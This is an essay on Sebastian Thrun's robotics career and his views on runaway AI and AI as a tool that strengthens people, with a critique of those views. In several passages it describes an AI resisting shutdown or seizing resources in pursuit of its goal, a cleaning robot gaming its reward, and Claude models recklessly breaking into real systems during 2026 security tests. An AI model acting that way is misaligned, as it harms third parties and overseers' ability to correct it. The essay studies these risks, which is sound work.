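# Sebastian Thrun on AI risk and on AI as a tool that strengthens people

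## Thrun's work and his 2006 talk at the Stanford Singularity Summit

Sebastian Thrun is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who led the Stanford University team behind Stanley, the robot car that won a race across the Mojave desert in 2005. He then founded Google's self-driving car project, now the robotaxi company Waymo, and Google X, Google's laboratory for speculative inventions. Since 2016 he has also taken a public position on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). He considers runaway AI, which improves itself so fast that people lose control of it, a remote possibility. He thinks AI mostly makes people more capable, and he worries more about hasty regulation.

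### Career

Thrun earned his doctorate at the University of Bonn and built some of his early robots at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, including one that guided visitors around a Smithsonian museum and another that assisted nurses in care homes. His Stanford web page, *Sebastian Thrun*, lists both among twenty-two companies, projects and institutions that he built or helped to build. At Stanford he revived the university's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which the computer scientist John McCarthy had founded in 1963, and became its director.

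Google bought one of Thrun's Stanford projects in 2007 and turned it into Street View. He then started Google's self-driving project and Google X. He also co-founded Google Brain, a research group whose members helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. In 2011 he put Stanford's introductory AI course online, and the response led him to co-found the online school Udacity, according to the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sebastian Thrun* episode. Udacity was valued at more than $1 billion before the consulting firm Accenture bought it in 2024, according to South Summit's speaker biography, *Sebastian Thrun*.

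His other ventures include Kitty Hawk, which built small electric aircraft, and Cresta, which sells AI that coaches call-centre staff while they talk to customers. The newest is a robotics startup called Dulo. Thrun named it at the end of a conference talk in San Francisco in August 2026 and said little more about it than that it was small and in robotics. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sebastian Thrun is building a stealth robotics startup* that Dulo's website describes "foundation models for hardware design". A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

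Thrun has built and sold AI products and courses throughout the years he has spoken about AI's dangers. His companies gain when customers trust AI and governments regulate it lightly, and he argues for both. This interest is a reason to check his claims against evidence he did not produce, but it does not make him wrong, and the same work taught him firsthand how AI systems fail.

### Stanley and machine learning

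The 2005 race was the second Grand Challenge of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. In the first, in March 2004, fifteen robots set out on a 142-mile course. The best covered 7.3 miles, as Thrun noted in the abstract of a later talk, *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge*. DARPA doubled the prize to $2 million and held the 2005 race on 8 October, over 132 miles. Twenty-three robots started and five finished. Stanley came first, in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds.

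*Stanley*, a 2006 paper by Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues in the *Journal of Field Robotics*, explains how the car worked. DARPA had told competitors that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically cover the course, so the Stanford team took a standard Volkswagen Touareg and treated the race as a software problem. Route planning played little part because, two hours before the start, each team received a file of 2,935 points that fixed the route, the width of the corridor and the speed limits. The hard part was finding the drivable surface inside that corridor at speed and steering around obstacles.

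Much of the software relied on machine learning, in which the computer infers rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. This helps in the desert because a programmer can't specify the colour of a road, which may be brown, black, red or tan. Texture is little better as a guide, because the sky is smooth too, as Thrun pointed out in a trade-show talk that Autoblog (2006) reported.

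Stanley carried five laser range finders on its roof. They measured the shape of the ground out to about 22 metres, which was enough for safe driving at 25 miles per hour. The team estimated that the car would need to reach 35. A colour camera covered ground more than 70 metres away, but a colour alone does not tell a computer whether a car can drive there. The team's answer was to use the lasers' findings close to the car as lessons for the camera. With each new picture, the software went through four steps:

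1. It selected a four-sided patch of ground, usually 10 to 20 metres ahead, that the lasers had found drivable throughout.
2. It located that patch in the camera picture and took the pixels inside it as examples of drivable ground.
3. It grouped the colours of those pixels into a few clusters and merged them into a memory of earlier clusters.
4. It removed the sky, then marked as drivable every pixel whose colour lay close to a remembered cluster, as long as the region connected with the laser patch.

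The third step is where the learning happens. The software stored each cluster as an average colour μ, a spread Σ and a pixel count m. To compare a new cluster with an old one, it computed

d = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ (Σ₁ + Σ₂)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂),

which measures the gap between the two average colours against their combined spread. If d fell below a threshold, the software treated the two as the same kind of ground and replaced the old average with a weighted one:

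μ ← (m₁μ₁ + m₂μ₂) / (m₁ + m₂).

A cluster built from many pixels therefore shifted slowly as the light changed. If no existing cluster was close enough, the software created a new one, replacing the cluster with the fewest pixels if the memory was full. It also reduced every cluster's pixel count slightly after each update, so old examples carried less weight. When Stanley drove from pavement onto grass at the qualifying event, the system adapted in less than a second.

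The team tested the method on data from the 2004 course. The table gives the share of drivable ground that the camera system recognised, with its false positives in the last row.

| Distance ahead | Flat desert roads | Mountain roads |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 90.5% | 88.3% |
| 20–35 m | 91.2% | 86.7% |
| 35–50 m | 88.0% | 80.1% |
| Over 50 m | 69.4% | 54.9% |
| False positives, all distances | 3.7% | 2.6% |

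These figures are modest for a driverless car, but Stanley could tolerate them because the camera controlled only its speed, never its steering. If the software found no drivable corridor within 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 miles per hour, a speed at which the lasers sufficed. When it missed a stretch of good road, Stanley only lost time. Even so, the camera may have decided the race. Thrun and colleagues calculated that without it Stanley would have needed about 7 hours and 5 minutes, eleven minutes more than its actual time. This was also its margin over the second-placed robot, from Carnegie Mellon.

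The team also used examples to improve the laser map. An error of less than half a degree in the car's estimated tilt could make flat ground look like an obstacle, and at first the map wrongly marked 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacles. The error grew with the time between two scans of the same spot, so the team replaced a fixed height limit with a probability test that accounted for that time. To tune the test, a person drove the car over clear ground, and the software labeled the strip the car had crossed as drivable and the strips on either side as obstacles. False alarms fell to 0.002% for the lasers at short range, while the camera's rate remained much higher.

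The car's reliability came as much from testing as from learning. In December 2004 a human driver had to step in about once a mile. By July 2005 this had fallen to once every 20 miles, and the car drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying event without a serious failure. During the race, however, the stream of laser data stalled seventeen times, which put phantom obstacles on the map, and the car swerved sharply four times to avoid them.

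Stanley's task was also easier than everyday driving. It could not drive in traffic, and when it caught up with a slower robot, officials stopped the other machine so that Stanley could pass it as a stationary obstacle. Its software also could not tell tall grass from rocks. Thrun and his colleagues listed both limits in their paper and named moving traffic as the most important problem the race left open.

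### The Singularity Summit

Seven months after the race, on 13 May 2006, Thrun spoke at the Singularity Summit, a free one-day conference at Stanford. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded the event with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page. A blogger quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* reported that more than 1,800 people filled the seats and another 1,000 were on the waiting list.

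An attendee's blog post, *Is the singularity near?*, reproduces the programme's definitions of the day's two main terms. The programme defined superintelligence as a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skill. It defined the singularity as a hypothesised point, brought on by superintelligence, beyond which present models of the future fail. The name comes from physics and suggests a horizon past which nobody can see.

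Runaway AI is one possible route to superintelligence. A program that became good enough at programming could improve itself. The new version would be better at making improvements than the old one, so the next gain would come sooner and might be larger, and the people in charge might have no time to correct a mistake. This process is also called an intelligence explosion. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had described it in 1993, in *Technological Singularity*, as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Not everyone who expected superintelligence thought it would arrive this way. In his own talk, Kurzweil asked whether the takeoff would be hard (rapid) or soft (gradual).

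An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI is only one possible source. The philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke on "Artificial Intelligence and existential risks", and the organisers had asked him whether superintelligence might help to reduce risks such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war. The organisers' press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) posted to a mailing list as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, listed questions of this kind for nine of the speakers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, addressed how people could shape an intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit. In a newspaper preview carried on the Center for Genetics and Society's site, he said that the result could be "very, very good if we get it right" and very bad otherwise.

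### Thrun's talk

The organisers asked Thrun how AI compared with human skills in light of the desert race. He called his talk "Toward human-level intelligence in autonomous cars", according to the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*.

Three attendees wrote about the talk. *Is the singularity near?* reports that Thrun mostly described the work on Stanley, said little about the singularity itself, and presented the car as the current state of the art in AI. It describes Thrun as the most rigorous speaker on a programme with few scientific ideas. Dick Lepre, an economics writer who covered the Summit for Daily Kos, liked the talk because it was lighthearted and because Thrun "had actually done something". According to Lepre, Thrun joked that the team loaded the race map in thirty seconds and spent the rest of the two hours drinking beer. Thrun also played down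 the win, since the next robots had finished close behind, and called it "a victory for the field". The third account, a blog post called *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006), mentions videos of Stanley, Thrun's warning to Palo Alto residents to watch out, and DARPA's next race, which would take place on city streets under California traffic law.

None of the three mentions any opinion from Thrun on whether AI might endanger humanity. Lepre was impatient with the other speakers' gloom and would have welcomed an ally, but does not claim Thrun as one. Thrun was answering a question about what machines could do at the time, so this should not be read as a dismissal of AI risk. His judgement that runaway AI is remote comes from statements he made a decade later.

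His predictions at the time were about driving. In the trade-show talk in early June 2006, Thrun said that traffic accidents were the leading cause of death between the ages of three and 33, and that even a road in stop-and-go traffic is 92% empty because human drivers need room to react. Autoblog summarized his case by saying that people "are poor drivers". He expected machines to take over driving in stages, beginning with cruise control that keeps its distance and warnings when a car drifts out of its lane. Later, a car might drop its owner at the office and park itself miles away, or give old people back their mobility. He told the audience that his family had recently had to take the car keys away from his elderly father.

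## Why Thrun considers runaway AI a remote possibility

Thrun argued against alarm about AI in a magazine article in June 2016 and in an on-stage interview at the TED conference in 2017. He said the AI of the time was too specialised to escape human control, an argument that holds only while AI stays that specialised. He did not call runaway AI impossible on either occasion.

### The 2016 article with Eric Schmidt

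Thrun wrote the article with Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. It appeared in *Fortune* three months after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Some well-known people were already warning of disaster. The day after the article appeared, Crowe (2016) noted in *Google: 'Stop Freaking Out' About AI* that Elon Musk had compared building AI to "summoning the demon".

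*Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidt and Thrun, 2016) uses two examples from history to answer fears about AI. People once thought that the Kodak camera would destroy art and that electricity was too dangerous to use. Schmidt and Thrun wrote that those fears subsided once millions of people had the technologies and developers worked on them openly and together. They saw the same openness in Google's release of TensorFlow, free machine-learning software whose code anyone can read and change.

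They thought the doomsday scenarios deserved "thoughtful consideration". But they argued that AI at that time did well only in "narrow, repetitive tasks" for which it had many examples, and that no researcher wanted to bring about a Hollywood dystopia. They therefore thought the right response was to get to work, as Google and other companies were already doing by studying how to let people interrupt an AI system whenever they needed to and how to protect such systems from cyberattack.

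Learning makes a machine harder to interrupt safely. If people stop a robot whenever it goes outdoors, the robot collects fewer rewards there, so it may learn to stay inside or to keep people away from the switch. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong described this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) and showed that some common learning methods avoid it or need only a small change to do so. This is the kind of progress Schmidt and Thrun had in mind, and it supports their view that safety is partly an engineering task. The good intentions of researchers are weaker evidence, because bridges sometimes collapse even though their engineers don't want them to.

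### Chris Anderson's questions at TED

Chris Anderson, who ran TED, pressed Thrun harder a year later. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Anderson wrote that humans were very unlikely to be the dominant intelligence on Earth in a thousand years, although he expected people and machines to merge rather than fight.

Thrun raised the subject first, according to the transcript on VoiceTube. He complained that people confuse what AI has actually done with an "overlord threat" in which it becomes conscious. He said he didn't want to walk into his kitchen and learn that the refrigerator had fallen in love with the dishwasher and his food was warm because he hadn't been nice enough.

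Anderson then described a danger that didn't involve feelings. Suppose a computer can rewrite its own code. It makes many copies of itself, changes each one, perhaps at random, and tests them against a goal such as a higher score on an intelligence test. It keeps the best version and repeats the process. Because computers are fast, everything might look fine in the laboratory on Thursday evening and be out of control by Friday morning.

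Thrun called runaway AI "a possibility, but it's a very remote possibility". He said that in machine learning, a computer that learns new rules is rewriting its code, and that AlphaGo had already done this when it played against itself. Yet there was no concern that AlphaGo would take over the world, he said, and it "can't even play chess".

This comparison leaves out a step. AlphaGo's games against itself improved its play, but its method of learning stayed as the engineers had written it. In Anderson's example, the program could also become better at improving itself. Whether such a process runs away depends on how each gain compares with the one before. If the first round of changes brings a gain g, and every later round brings r times the gain of the previous round, the total is

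g + gr + gr² + gr³ + …

A self-improving program can be modeled as gaining g in its first round and r times the previous gain in each later round. When r is below 1, the total gain never exceeds g / (1 − r), and progress levels off. When r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, and it grows faster if the rounds become shorter. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself without endangering anyone, but its example provides no estimate of r for a program that works on its own method of learning.

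Thrun's point about chess also became outdated quickly. In December 2017, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which used one learning method to reach superhuman strength at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Thrun's broader claim about specialisation still held, because AlphaZero needed separate training for each game.

Anderson made the same objection on stage, saying that these were all single-domain systems. He and Thrun had just seen a computer that could nearly pass a university entrance test, and he asked whether there might be a different kind of runaway effect as AI broadened. "That's where I draw the line, honestly," Thrun replied. He said that the chance existed and he didn't want to downplay it, but he thought it was remote and it was not on his mind.

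Thrun considered runaway AI a remote possibility because every success in AI so far had been extremely specialised and had depended on massive amounts of data. For example, AlphaGo couldn't drive a car, and Google's self-driving car couldn't control a motorcycle. He saw almost no progress on general AI, which can handle most intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones. His test for general AI was that a person should be able to ask it to invent special relativity or string theory.

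Anderson later cited the writer Martin Ford's argument that computers would match the intelligence people had always used to find new kinds of work. Thrun said he hadn't seen "any real progress on creativity". He said AI had advanced only at repetitive work, such as searching legal documents, drafting contracts and screening chest X-rays, and concluded that such specialised systems posed no big threat to humanity.

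Thrun repeated the judgement to the podcaster Lex Fridman in December 2019. He said AI was "really far away" from general intelligence and that he, then 52, did not expect to see machine superiority in his lifetime. He explained that people do many different things and often learn from a few experiences, while machines still needed very large sets of repetitive data.

### The argument in outline

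Thrun never laid his argument out formally, but its parts are roughly these:

1. People have feared new technologies before, and their fears faded as the technologies spread.
2. AI succeeds only at specialised, repetitive tasks for which it has a great many examples.
3. AI has made almost no progress towards generality or creativity.
4. A machine takeover would require general AI, and perhaps a conscious one.
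5. Engineers can deal with the hazards that remain.

He concludes that runaway AI is possible but remote, and that it calls for thought and research instead of alarm.

Thrun's argument depends mostly on his claims about specialisation and creativity. The comparison with electricity and cameras adds little, because examples chosen for their good outcomes can't show how often such fears are wrong. Early warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol were right. Even the fear of electricity had a basis, since electricity killed people. It became safe enough for homes partly because worried people introduced fuses, insulation and wiring codes.

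The historical record is even less help with an existential risk. Societies learned to handle electricity through accidents they survived, but nobody can learn from extinction. Anyone who looks back will also find that humanity has survived every technology so far, however large the risks were.

In the Fridman interview, Thrun said the United States had dealt with "much more dangerous technology, like nuclear energy", and had kept its nuclear weapons safe too. This is a closer comparison for a technology that might kill a great many people, but it fits poorly with the 2016 article. Schmidt and Thrun argued there that earlier fears ended because people developed the technologies openly and put them in the hands of millions, which is not how governments tried to make nuclear weapons safe.

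In *Sebastian Thrun and his positive faith in technology* (Heuer, 2021), Thrun says that the Ottoman Empire considered the printing press evil, while countries that allowed printed books had to learn to tell truth from fiction. People often fear new technologies for poor reasons, so it is fair to expect anyone who warns about AI to explain how the harm would happen.

### Whether the danger depends on consciousness

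The best-known warnings explain why an AI might escape human control without assuming that it is conscious. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could make more of them if it controlled more material and energy and if nobody switched it off. A sufficiently capable system would therefore have reason to seize resources and prevent people from stopping it, even with no goal of hurting anyone. Almost any other goal would give it the same reasons. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the simpler example of a robot ordered to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.

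Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that if people create systems more powerful than themselves without being able to control them, they will lose any say over their own existence, as chimpanzees have lost theirs to humans. He wanted general AI to wait until its makers could show how to make it safe, in a way that convinced scientists and that the public broadly accepted. In a discussion that Aaronson posted on his blog, Eliezer Yudkowsky expressed a similar worry about a system much smarter than people, with preferences they could not shape, that did not care about them "one way or the other".

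Crowe discussed the 2016 article alongside *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a recent paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere, which uses the example of a robot that cleans offices. If the designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision or cover the mess with something it can't see through. It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. It might also put a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying a new way of mopping, or apply habits from a factory floor that are dangerous in an office. Crowe considered these worries more practical than any doomsday scenario, and they are. But some of them involve the same mistake that Bostrom and Russell describe, in a much less capable machine. The designers give the machine a goal that differs from what they want, and it pursues the goal it was given.

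Thrun's joke about the refrigerator therefore responds to a worry that these writers don't have. So does his remark to Fridman that AI is a tool "like a shovel", whose ethics always lie with the people who use it. Unlike a shovel, an AI agent pursues a goal through many steps that it chooses itself, and its choices can surprise the person who set the goal.

This does not make a catastrophe likely. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who took part in the same discussion as Yudkowsky, considered human extinction an extreme and not particularly likely outcome. Bostrom's argument also depends on a system being highly capable in many fields, since a paperclip machine that can only bend wire is harmless. Thrun's claim about specialisation addresses this requirement, and it was a strong reply in 2017.

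### How general AI has become

The systems that Thrun described in 2017 each did one job, but a leading language model in 2026 can do many, such as translating a letter, writing software and working through a physics calculation.

AI still thrives on massive amounts of data, as Thrun said. But developers now train a single model on a very broad mixture of data, and the model can then take on tasks for which it has seen few or no examples. A shortage of examples therefore no longer confines a system to one field in the way he described.

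Results in mathematics also count against his claim about creativity. In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long computers need to solve a basic kind of logic problem, on which researchers had built many other results. "The Exponential Time Refutation" (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. According to "OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere" (GeekRadar, December 2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces, on 4 December. It would be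 hard to call this work repetitive, because no solutions to the two problems existed for the models to be trained on.

Physics comes closer to the test that Thrun proposed. Chandra et al. (October 2026), in "TheoPhysEval", gave OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Graders first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors. But these were well-defined problems that physicists had already posed. To invent special relativity, Einstein had to decide which assumptions about space and time to give up, and a set of calculations does not test that ability.

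The models still do poorly on less well-defined work, which supports a weaker version of Thrun's claim. "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its staff. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

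The last of these faults matters for Anderson's scenario because a program that improves itself has to identify which of its new versions is better. In mathematics a computer can check a proof, so a model can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. Much of AI research has no such check, and a model that favours its own weaker work may keep the wrong changes. This is a more specific reason to doubt that self-improvement would run away overnight than the claim that AI is narrow.

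Forecasters who follow the subject closely nevertheless expect the loop to close soon. The AI Futures Project's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026) estimated that AI is already speeding up research at one leading laboratory. All the update's forecasters think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. These forecasts could be wrong by years, but they concern the process that Thrun thought too remote to occupy him, and they rest on an estimate of what AI is already doing in a laboratory.

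Thrun limited his claims to the AI of "the present date", and they were largely accurate in 2017. They can't support the same conclusion in 2026. His main reason for calling runaway AI a remote possibility was that AI lacked general ability, although general ability alone does not produce a runaway process.

### Thrun's statements since ChatGPT

Thrun does not appear to have said anything in print about human extinction or runaway AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it is unclear whether he still considers the danger remote. He discussed the future of AI in an hour-long interview in February 2024, but the description in Metacast's *Sebastian Thrun, AI Pioneer & Tech Entrepreneur* (2024) mentions neither extinction nor runaway AI.

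Some of his peers have changed their views. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak about AI's dangers and said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023). Schmidt appears to have changed his expectations too. He seems to be the speaker who predicts superintelligence "within 10 years" in the Moonshots Podcast's *Eric Schmidt superintelligence* transcript (2025), which does not label its speakers. Thrun told Heuer in 2021 that a scientist should be willing to change his mind when new data arrives, though he was talking about business, not AI risk.

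Thrun now seems to expect more from AI than help with repetitive tasks, judging by his startup Dulo. Stanciuc reported that the goal of its hardware design work is "manufacturing at lightspeed". Design is closer to the creative work in which he saw no real progress in 2017.

Thrun's remarks in another interview, *Sebastian Thrun on the next wave of AI* (Heuer, 2026), are harder to reconcile with his earlier argument. He said that when large language models first appeared, no one understood that they could write software or speak Italian, and that people discovered "by happenstance" that they were good at coding. He meant this to encourage companies to experiment. But programming is the skill a self-improving system would need most, and by his account the models had it before anyone noticed. If important abilities can appear in this way, a lack of visible progress towards general AI in 2017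 was weak evidence that it was far off.

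## AI as a tool that makes people more capable

Thrun argues for AI by comparing it with older tools. At a 2016 conference in San Francisco, he said that technology had so far gone into "replacing our muscles" and that AI would make "our brains stronger" (TechRadar, *Former Google VP thinks AI will improve humanity*). In PBS NewsHour's *Will artificial intelligence help us solve every problem?* (2017), he compared AI's effect on the brain with the steam engine's effect on muscle. He added that every technology can be abused, just as a kitchen knife can cut food or hurt somebody.

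Thrun used the knife example again around 2020 in an interview with Görlach in *Technology, AI and ethics*, saying that "the person decides whether to act ethically". At about the same time, he repeated his shovel comparison to the insurer Swiss Life, calling AI "a better shovel" that people would still dig with. In February 2026, he told Heuer that AI, like farm machinery, enhances workers and doesn't really replace them.

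These comparisons combine three claims: AI adds to what people can do, people stay in charge of it, and jobs change more than they disappear. One can be true without the others. Tractors made each farmer far more productive, and farmers stayed in control of them, but most farm jobs disappeared.

### Skin cancer diagnosis

Thrun's best-known evidence that AI can make people more capable comes from his research group at Stanford. In *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network, a program made of layers of adjustable calculations, to recognise skin cancer in photographs. They started with a network that had already learned to sort 1.28 million everyday pictures into 1,000 categories, replaced its final layer, and retrained the whole network on pictures of 2,032 skin diseases grouped into 757 classes.

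For each new picture, the network gives every class a probability. The software then adds up the probabilities of the malignant classes:

P(malignant) = Σ P(v), summed over every malignant class v.

If the total reaches a chosen threshold, the software reports a suspected cancer. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms, so the researchers reported two measures:

- sensitivity = cancers correctly identified / all cancers
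- specificity = harmless lesions correctly identified / all harmless lesions

They compared the network with dermatologists on three tasks, using pictures of lesions that a biopsy had already settled.

| Task | Pictures | Cancers among them | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma or harmless growth | 135 | 65 | 25 |
| Melanoma or mole, ordinary photographs | 130 | 33 | 22 |
| Melanoma or mole, through a skin microscope | 111 | 71 | 21 |

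The dermatologists said whether they would biopsy or treat each lesion, or reassure the patient. The network did better than their average on all three tasks, and at a suitable threshold it also beat most of them individually.

Thrun described the results a little more generously in his TED talk. According to the transcript on VoiceTube, he said that his students had trained the network on 129,000 images, tested it against 25 dermatologists and matched "the best human dermatologists". The full collection had 129,450 images, including 127,463 for training and validation. Only the carcinoma task involved 25 dermatologists. Some of them did better than the network, so the results support comparing it with a typical specialist, not with the best.

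The test also differed from ordinary clinical practice. Cancers made up between a quarter and two-thirds of the pictures, a far higher share than doctors usually see, and the dermatologists could not examine the patient or ask about the lesion's history. Esteva and colleagues called for tests in real clinics.

Thrun told the TED audience about a Stanford dermatologist who had judged a mole harmless, then checked it with the group's iPhone app, which classified it as melanoma. The doctor ordered a biopsy, which found an aggressive melanoma. Thrun had received many requests for the app, but he wanted clinical tests first because people might trust a wrong answer and stay away from a doctor. His caution was justified, as Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues (2026), in *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, found that the sensitivity of phone apps for self-screening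 ranged from 0% to 98%.

Doctors diagnose skin cancer more accurately when they use AI software. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) pooled ten studies that compared clinicians with and without AI help. With AI, sensitivity rose from 74.8% to 81.1% and specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%. Among 1,000 lesions, 50 of them cancers, this would mean about three more cancers found and 44 fewer false alarms. Clinicians who were not skin specialists gained most, with sensitivity rising from 66.3% to 79.3%.

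Sollis and colleagues report a much larger benefit for generalists, 28 percentage points, but this seems to be a misreading. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, which has the same figures, 64.6% is the sensitivity of generalists and 92.5% is that of AI working alone.

Most of the studies that Krakowski and colleagues pooled took place under experimental conditions, but a few involved real patients. In South Korea, Han and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 576 patients with suspected skin cancer to trainee doctors with or without AI. The trainees with AI diagnosed 53.9% of cases correctly, compared with 43.8% for those without it. The gain came mainly from trainees outside dermatology. In a 2023 study by Winkler and colleagues, dermatologists with AI help found every melanoma, though there were only 38, and correctly cleared 83.7% of harmless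 lesions, according to *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*.

Much less is known about darker skin. Sollis and colleagues counted 35 public image collections, and only three recorded skin tone. They also cite a review in which just one of 114 studies reported results for every skin type. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) tested three programs on 656 pictures chosen to represent light and dark skin. All three did worse on dark skin. Further training on the new pictures closed the gap, which suggests the training data was largely at fault.

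AI help can improve doctors' diagnoses overall while widening the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin. Groh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed pictures of 46 skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors. Without AI help, both groups were less accurate on dark skin. AI raised both groups' accuracy by more than a third, but the primary-care doctors improved more on light skin than on dark.

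Doctors may also lose skills that they stop practising. When Swiss Life asked about this, Thrun answered that his email program corrects his spelling, which makes him more competent. This is true while the program is running, but depending on software is different from learning from it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

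### Lee Sedol and professional Go

Go is a better test of whether people learn from AI. In 2016 Schmidt and Thrun wrote that Lee Sedol had come to understand the game much more deeply by playing AlphaGo and had since "dramatically improved". They added, "We could all be like Sedol." But they were writing only three months after the match. Sedol won a run of games that spring, but a strong player can do that without improving.

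The Go player Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also quarrelled with the professional players' association, so AI may not have been his only reason.

Professional Go players as a group did improve. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program stronger than any human to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose after AI surpassed people. Players also tried new moves more often, and those moves were better than earlier novelties.

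This is good evidence for Thrun's general claim, better than the example he chose. Lee Sedol's retirement doesn't contradict the claim, since a tool can raise the standard of play and still take away a champion's reason for playing.

Thrun also argued that people and machines do best together. At TED, Anderson brought up a chess contest that former world champion Garry Kasparov had described, in which two amateurs using three ordinary programs outplayed a grandmaster. Thrun said Kasparov was "exactly correct". Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner usually adds little.

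Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The combination tended to improve on the better one's results when that was the person, and to fall short of them when it was the AI. AI may therefore strengthen people at some tasks only until it outperforms them, after which employers have less reason to keep the person.

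### Whether people stay in charge

Thrun told Swiss Life it was important for "people [to] stay in charge" and that he saw no reason this would change, except perhaps in Hollywood science fiction. He said people already live with machines that surpass them, such as cars, which go faster than anyone can run.

But a driver chooses a car's route and makes the turns, while an AI agent chooses many of its own steps. In 2026, some of those steps went badly wrong. "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly pursued their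 assigned tasks, but it found no attempt at concealment.

Thrun could reply that people caused these incidents by setting the tasks, giving the models false information and misconfiguring the tests. The models did not invent a goal of their own, and the people who deploy a dangerous tool are responsible for the damage it does.

This reply is right about responsibility, but being responsible for a machine is different from controlling it. A person using a knife is responsible for it and also controls it, because they make every cut. In the security tests, people chose the task, but the models continued when the evidence suggested that the targets were real, and no person had decided to break into those systems.

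In 2018 Thrun said that people should hold final authority over life-changing decisions. As a rule for using AI, this is easier to defend than a prediction that people will stay in charge whatever happens. It fits medicine well because a doctor can review the program's answer before treating anyone. It is harder to apply to an agent that takes hundreds of steps. Approving every step would save a person little time, but checking only the result may reveal a mistake too late. It may also be hard to tell in advance which steps will matter.

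Having the final say also doesn't guarantee that a doctor will judge independently. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl and colleagues (2020) found that good AI advice made clinicians more accurate and that faulty advice misled even experts. In Thrun's story about the mole, the dermatologist decided to trust the iPhone "a little bit more than myself". That trust probably helped the patient, but it would have done harm if the app had wrongly cleared a melanoma that the doctor had correctly suspected.

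### Work and jobs

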